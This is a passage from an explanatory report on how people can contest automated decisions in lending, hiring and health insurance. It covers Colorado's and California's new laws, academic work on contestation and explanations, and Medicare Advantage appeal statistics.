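In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought that people in that profession earned too little.

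Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* confirms that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The notice also says that the bureau is cutting back its enforcement and that companies had no strong reason to rely on non-binding documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau does not intend to enforce the circulars while it reviews them.

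The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B. The commentary still requires the reasons to describe the factors a lender actually considered, and Appendix C still warns against simply checking the closest reason on the form. The main argument of the 2023 circular rests on these provisions, so the withdrawal does not undermine it. Other federal agencies also supervise lenders, and applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In practice, though, the CFPB is now less likely to take enforcement action against a lender over a vague notice.

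### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado has a broader law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The act applies when software "materially influences" one of these decisions. The output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people or by recommending a result. Clerical uses don't count. The lender's score clearly qualifies, since the officer confirmed the refusal a minute after opening the file. The case would be harder to classify if the officer had studied the documents first and then glanced at a score that agreed.

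The act's definition of the technology includes even a simple formula, but it excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise information for human review. A language model could therefore fall outside the act even if its faulty summary of a credit bureau file led to a wrong refusal.

Developers must give deployers:

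- a general statement of the intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as they know them
- known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use the system
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information deployers need for their own notices, or word that the developer is withholding some of it

Developers must also report material updates. The hypothetical 45-day limit on card balances would belong in the third item, but the act does not expressly require the lender to follow that limit, whereas the EU's AI Act would. A bank that builds a model only for its own use is not a developer under the act, so it does not have to provide these documents.

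Before using the system, the deployer must give clear notice, but a prominent public posting or a link near the application form is enough. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the software played. It must also explain how to exercise the rights to correction and human review, and how to ask for more information. On request, the person can learn the name, version and developer of the system, and the types and sources of personal data the system used.

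This list does not include the reasons for the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn from a letter that software ranked the applications and a manager used the ranking, but not why they ranked low. Lenders can use their federal notice to comply with Colorado's act if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. A refused borrower would then learn both the reasons for the refusal and the role of the software.

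A person can ask to correct inaccurate data but not a score, prediction or opinion. In the loan case, the applicant could ask to correct the entry for the closed card, but reconsidering the −1 would be up to a reviewer. The reviewer must have training, authority to overrule the decision and access to the principal factors behind the output. They must consider the available primary evidence and may not default to the software's result. A reviewer who met this standard would read the card company's letter. But deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives them a ground for refusing.

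The act requires reviewers to have access to the principal factors but does not require deployers to send them to the affected person. This is odd, because a deployer that can brief its reviewer already has most of what it needs to write a list of reasons.

Developers and deployers must keep records for three years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs. But the duty covers records "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, and the examples are version numbers and lists of changes. A lender might keep proof that it sent the notice but delete the credit bureau file that contained the error.

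Many organisations are exempt from some or all of these duties. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms are treated as complying in their insurance business. Most duties do not apply to health providers and health insurers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except in decisions about employment. These organisations need only give patients a general notice, with fuller disclosures when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. The act also exempts federally regulated medical devices and fraud-prevention software. A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person so, but unlike in Europe, no judge or regulator routinely inspects what it withheld.

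Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided US$46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work needed 0.4 of a full-time post. Someone who never receives the required letter can complain but cannot sue under the act. They can still sue for discrimination under existing law. The act also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto its vendor or customer.

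### What Colorado dropped

The act replaced a 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, that never took effect. The earlier law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature removed that duty, according to the compliance company GLACIS. The law firm Holland & Knight explains on Mondaq that the legislature also dropped mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The new statute also omits the 2024 law's requirement that deployers state the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

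Supporters of the change argued that the 2024 law would be expensive to follow. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry feared that the law would drive companies out of the state. The training company AI CERTs reports that supporters also say the new act keeps public notice, correction and human review while removing excessive paperwork. Because the 2024 law never applied, there is no record of its costs or benefits to test these claims against.

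The best argument against dropping Colorado's impact assessments is that individual notices cannot reveal a pattern. A person can check their own data, but only someone with access to many cases can see whether a model rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The assessments might have become routine paperwork, but they would at least have required deployers to check for such patterns. Colorado's attorney general can add detail to the notices by rule, but probably cannot bring back assessments that the legislature repealed.

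### The rules and the lawsuit

The act required the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), a first draft released in August 2026, restored the duty to give the principal reasons. Under the draft, as in federal credit law, citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) warned that employers could not use a hiring tool for Colorado jobs if its vendor was unable to supply the principal reasons for each output.

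The same draft offered two tests for whether software had materially influenced a decision. Under both, certain facts created a presumption of influence, which a company could rebut by showing independent human judgement, but the tests required different amounts of evidence. The draft also barred human reviewers from using automated decision-making tools in their review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

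Business groups wanted the rules to require less. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a revised draft of 6 October still went beyond the statute. He asked for at least 12 months to comply. The department had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding. His concern about timing was reasonable, since companies would receive the final rules only weeks before having to follow them. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, urged the department to strengthen the rules.

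The department has adopted its rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026). They extend to loan servicing and debt collection, so they cover decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. They also set out when a company may decline a request for human review. If the rules keep the August draft's duty to give reasons, companies may challenge it, because the statute mentions only the decision and the software's role. The attorney general could answer that the legislature asked for rules that give people "meaningful and understandable information".

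The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice later joined the case. The suit could delay the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. The suit attacks a law that Colorado has since replaced, so xAI would probably need new arguments to stop the current one. In late November, the start date was still 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

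### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses covered by that law, which leaves out many smaller ones. They also set a higher threshold for automation than Colorado's act, applying only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

California's rules let people ask how the system processed their data to produce the output about them, which is closer to the European approach than to a list of reasons. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders and credit bureaus hold under federal law. Colorado's act reaches data that California's rules do not (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). California's rules may therefore add little for someone refused a loan, while a job applicant whom software rejected without human involvement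 could learn a good deal.

| | Federal credit law | Colorado's act | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any refusal of credit, automated or not | Software materially influences the decision | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
| Notice before use | None | Yes, which may be a public posting | Yes |
| Explanation | Principal reasons, or the right to request them | The decision and the software's role | On request, the logic behind the person's result |
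| Who can enforce it | Public authorities and applicants | The attorney general | Public authorities |

### A fixed list or an open standard

The American list gives applicants reasons quickly and at low cost. They get a notice within 30 days, whereas the Austrian woman who was refused a €10 phone contract was still in court more than five years after first winning her case. Regulators can also check a fixed list in bulk. An examiner could recalculate the reasons for 10,000 refusals and count how often the lender had named the wrong factor. It would be much harder to judge whether 10,000 free-form explanations were "meaningful".

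An open standard adapts better to complex models. German courts could order SCHUFA to state what a score would have been without a particular debt, and even why its data predict repayment. An American applicant has no comparable claim under Regulation B, which lets a lender cite "length of residence" without further explanation. Regulation B's list of reasons worked well when lenders used a dozen factors with familiar names, but it works less well when the four largest of 200 inputs account for under a third of the result.

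Lawmakers could keep the list and require slightly more detail in each entry. An entry such as "Credit utilisation: 60%, from card balances last updated on 31 March" fits on one line, and a lender could already include it voluntarily. The applicant would have seen from the date alone that the figure still included the closed card.

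## Whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions

A notice that gave the date of the card balances would help the refused applicant contest the decision, but most technical research on explanations has studied recourse instead. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by what has to change. Recourse is for an applicant who would not have repaid the loan, and good advice changes both the applicant's chance of repaying and the lender's decision. Contestation is for an applicant who would have repaid, so only the decision has to change.

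### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues, writing in May 2026, judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe this at the time. The lender therefore relies on probabilities and accepts some risk of error, which it sets through its threshold of about 73%. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true probability of repayment, given correct values for the inputs, is above the threshold. In symbols:

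normatively correct decision: d* = y

epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the person would repay, x stands for the true inputs and τ for the threshold. The lender has only a model's estimate p̂ of the true probability P and the recorded inputs x̃, and either can be wrong.

Someone with a correct score of 0.8 has a 69% chance of repaying. If that person would have repaid, the refusal was normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, because the lender followed the evidence it had chosen to use. With a corrected file, the applicant with the closed card had a 78% chance of repaying. If the formula is accurate, that refusal was epistemically incorrect, even if the applicant would not have repaid.

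Holding lenders to their own aims is practical because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender. But this approach leaves out objections to the aims themselves. A Dutch parent who really had forgotten a signature could not have contested losing a year's allowance this way, because the tax office was applying the rule as it intended. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to the existing research on fairness.

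### What a strange explanation proves

Many scholars hope that explanations will expose errors by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for such clashes in a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344, and a counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the tree has probably made a mistake. But the mistake could be either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382, and finding it would help the applicant only if it was the refusal.

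Sometimes there is no mistake. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old with nearly identical files differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract.

LIME, which shows how each input affects the score near one person's case, has a similar weakness. In a constructed example, the true probability rises with an input while the model's estimate falls. LIME would correctly show the estimate falling, which is the wrong direction. But at a point where the true probability is 60% and the estimate is 80%, approval is still the right decision because both are above the 50% threshold.

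The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that nearly always determines the model's answer in similar cases, such as "refuse anyone with utilisation above 60% and under five years of history". An applicant might reply that large savings are reason enough to approve a loan. If the reply is correct, the model must be wrong about some people whom both rules cover, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this applicant may not be one of them. Their argument about anchors is less convincing than the rest, because the person in their counterexample does not meet the condition in the competing rule. An applicant who does have the savings can show that the refusal was wrong by proving that such savings are enough, although this is hard to prove.

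The German example shows that such clashes happen, but not how often. The tree, grown without limit, was right in 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have done slightly better.

### Evidence that warrants reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the person's own case. One is disagreement about that person between models that perform equally well overall. Such disagreement can arise because developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random number that starts the process. Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

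Suppose the lender trains 25 equally good models, and 14 would refuse an applicant while 11 would approve. Only one answer can be correct, so either 14 or 11 of the models are wrong. A model picked at random has at least an 11 in 25 (44%) chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models that give the less common answer.

This bound applies to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. It does not mean that a particular refusal has a 44% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 11 approving models are wrong and the applicant has no grounds for complaint. A split vote is therefore a strong reason for an officer to review the file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision without a review.

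Agreement between the models proves little if the data are wrong. If all 25 models are given the same false utilisation figure of 60%, they might all refuse the applicant with the closed card. On the corrected file, their decisions might differ. For example, a formula that fitted past borrowers equally well but counted each year of credit history as 0.1 points instead of 0.2 would give 1.2 − 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85, which is still a refusal.

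Wrong input values are the most direct evidence that a decision was wrong. The applicant has to prove the true value, here with the card company's letter, and show that it changes the result. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data the lender used and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Entering 15% would return 1.25 and an approval. The lender could hardly object that its formula might be wrong about the corrected file, because it used the same formula to refuse the loan.

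Finally, a fact outside the model's inputs can override its prediction. Suppose the 60% had been right but the applicant had substantial savings, which the formula leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model with an extra piece of information makes no more errors on average than the best possible model without it. They conclude that lenders should let people submit such facts, especially if the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the case.

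How strong new evidence must be depends on the applicant's score. The refused applicant needs 2 more points, so the evidence must multiply the odds of repayment by e², or about 7.4. Savings of that size would have to be 7.4 times as common among otherwise similar borrowers who repay as among those who don't. For someone with a score of 0.8, the odds need to be multiplied by only 1.2, so fairly modest evidence would be enough.

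A lender seldom has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant and an officer have to argue over how much it should count. The proof also compares models that have the extra information about everyone, whereas applicants send in only the facts that help them. An officer who took every such letter at face value would approve too many loans.

### Reopening a case and reversing it

In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to make a lender review a decision (the triggering standard) from the evidence needed to reverse it (the overturn standard). They base their account of contestability on the triggering standard, which requires less evidence, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that warrants reversal.

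That difference explains much of their disagreement about counterfactuals. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, but reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. His case needs the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that the test penalised his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the job. The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be sufficient on its own. Freiesleben and colleagues do not dispute this, because they leave discrimination out of their analysis.

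A person may need many counterfactuals to rule out discrimination. Changing only race or only gender might not affect a result that changing both would reverse. If there are ten characteristics that an employer is not allowed to consider, there are 1,023 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can also leave out the damaging ones.

The two papers largely agree about errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to name a debt level that she already met. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it was correct. Both papers also support letting people test inputs of their own choosing. Huang and Grote add that many people would not know what to test, and propose case workers with legal and statistical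 knowledge to help them.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, and leave conflicts of interest to future work, whereas Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial, since an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face a lawsuit. A sensible procedure would use both standards. A card balance 70 days old should be enough to make an officer check the file, and the card company's letter should be enough to reverse the refusal.

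### How explanations affect the people who read them

Explanations can make people more satisfied with a decision without making them better at judging it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people rated decisions by both humans and machines as fairer when they received clear, individual reasons. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) report a similar result from an experiment with 267 people and a loan scenario. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

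None of these results shows that anyone caught a mistake. Someone who receives a letter clearly explaining that they were refused because of a utilisation of 60% may find the refusal fair and never check the figure.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help from a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also explained its diagnosis by highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points was too small to distinguish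 from chance, even though the highlighting should have alerted clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the X-ray.

Simple models don't necessarily help people overturn wrong decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York flats. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This weakens the case for readable models, although the participants were not professionals and had no documents to check.

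The loan officer would have faced a harder task than either group, because nothing in the attribution would have looked strange. The officer needed the date of the card balance, which feature attributions do not normally include.

### Few people appeal, and many who do win

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people and some disabled people. Many treatments require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

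The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Denials | Appealed | Successful appeals | Share of all denials reversed |
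|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among these denials was probably lower than the four-fifths among appealed denials. But if only one in five was a mistake, over 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly twice the number of denials that insurers reversed.

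A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case the insurer decided correctly on an incomplete file, much as the lender did with the closed card, but the patient still waited for care.

Success rates vary too much for one figure to represent appeals in general. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. The figure was 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. If almost every appeal succeeds, whether patients get care may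 depend mainly on whether someone appeals.

AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings*. Those variations may justify checking requests, but they do not explain why insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that patients challenged.

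Who reviews an appeal may also matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the largest insurers' decisions on non-urgent requests in 2025. Appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. The three groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that the reviewer matters.

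### How far software made those decisions

None of these figures separates automated denials from human ones. The closest evidence concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers. It handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

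Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, describe an industry that sells tools to predict how much therapy patients will need and when they can leave a hospital or nursing home. NaviHealth's algorithm is one of the most widely used. According to a document filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), a US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. The investigators allege that the rise coincided with the use of naviHealth's tool, nH Predict. A lawsuit similarly claims improper reliance on the tool.

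The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the software caused the denials. The summary of the inspector general's report includes the question of whether contractors get enough training and oversight, which suggests that software did not decide alone. The figures also don't show whether patients who received better explanations appealed or won more often.

Court cases allow a rough comparison of people with and without access to evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, people with full or partial access to evidence won 101 of 109 (93%), and people with no access won 1 of 11. The paper's central claim is that people cannot verify an explanation without evidence. For example, an applicant may learn that her credit history is "insufficient" but have no way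 to check the assessment.

Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not prove that evidence causes people to win. The coding adds to this problem. Stewart, who coded every case alone, counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. People with stronger cases would tend to fall into the first group for that reason alone. Evidence also did not help where the law barred the claim. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because Section 230, an American statute, protected the companies from liability.

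### What a reviewer needs

In January 2026 the US government began a trial called WISeR, in which companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare in six states. A qualified clinician must review every denial. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records of the programme, responds that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them.

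Field evidence suggests that reviewers can resist a wrong score if they have other information about the case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on an explanation of the score.

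The loan officer had the authority to overrule the score but spent only a minute on the file and had no newer balance to compare with the old one. Suppose requesting and reading an up-to-date balance takes ten minutes. Doing this for 10,000 refusals a year would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. If only a fifth of the files contain balances more than 45 days old, checking just those would take about 330 hours.

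Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice, for instance by having them decide before they see it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A lender that chose its review screen by asking officers which one they preferred might therefore choose one that is less effective at reducing reliance on wrong advice.

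A lender can measure the quality of its reviews by adding test files with known errors to the queue. If officers confirm 95 out of 100 wrong refusals, their sign-off is very weak evidence that a refusal is correct. It is just as important to test whether officers overturn correct refusals, because an officer who overruled every refusal would catch all 100 errors but also approve many loans that people could not repay.

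Reviewers also need a reason to disagree. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, companies in the WISeR trial receive no payment for a denial that a patient or provider later overturns through a claims appeal. This penalty is sensible but weak if few people appeal. At traditional Medicare's 2022 rates, it would apply to about 2 in 100 denials. The wait can harm even patients who win. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the programme denied an injection on 4 March 2026 to a retired mailman named Edgerly, who had severe back pain. His provider appealed, and the programme approved the injection on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application.

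### Patterns that no applicant can see

Even if explanations rarely help individuals win, auditors and courts can use them to find faults that affect many people. With the decisions of 19 insurers, the inspector general could see that they denied nursing-facility care to 40% of nursing-home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of everyone else who did. A single refused patient could not have known this.

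This defence is partly right, but the inspector general found the pattern by counting requests, denials and appeals, not by reading explanations. The data that insurers publish for consumers are less useful because, as KFF notes, insurers have to publish only percentages, without the number of requests or a breakdown by type of treatment. An auditor needs those figures first. Explanations become useful once the auditor has found an unusual denial rate and wants to know which input or rule produced it.

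Individual tests and wider patterns can also support each other. The US employment regulator, the EEOC, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older job applicants. According to the EEOC's complaint, one applicant applied twice, changing nothing but the date of birth to a more recent one, and got an interview only the second time. This counterfactual was enough to start an investigation. Stewart attributes the case's success to output data from many applicants, which showed that the software systematically filtered out older people. The company settled in 2023 for US$365,000.

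An auditor's finding helps people who have already been refused only if someone reopens their cases. Suppose the case of the closed card showed the lender that old balances were a problem, and it searched a year's refusals and found 300 that included a card closed before the application. If these applicants appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, only about 35 would have appealed. Instead of relying on appeals, the lender could correct all 300 files, run the formula again and write to everyone whose score now reached the threshold.
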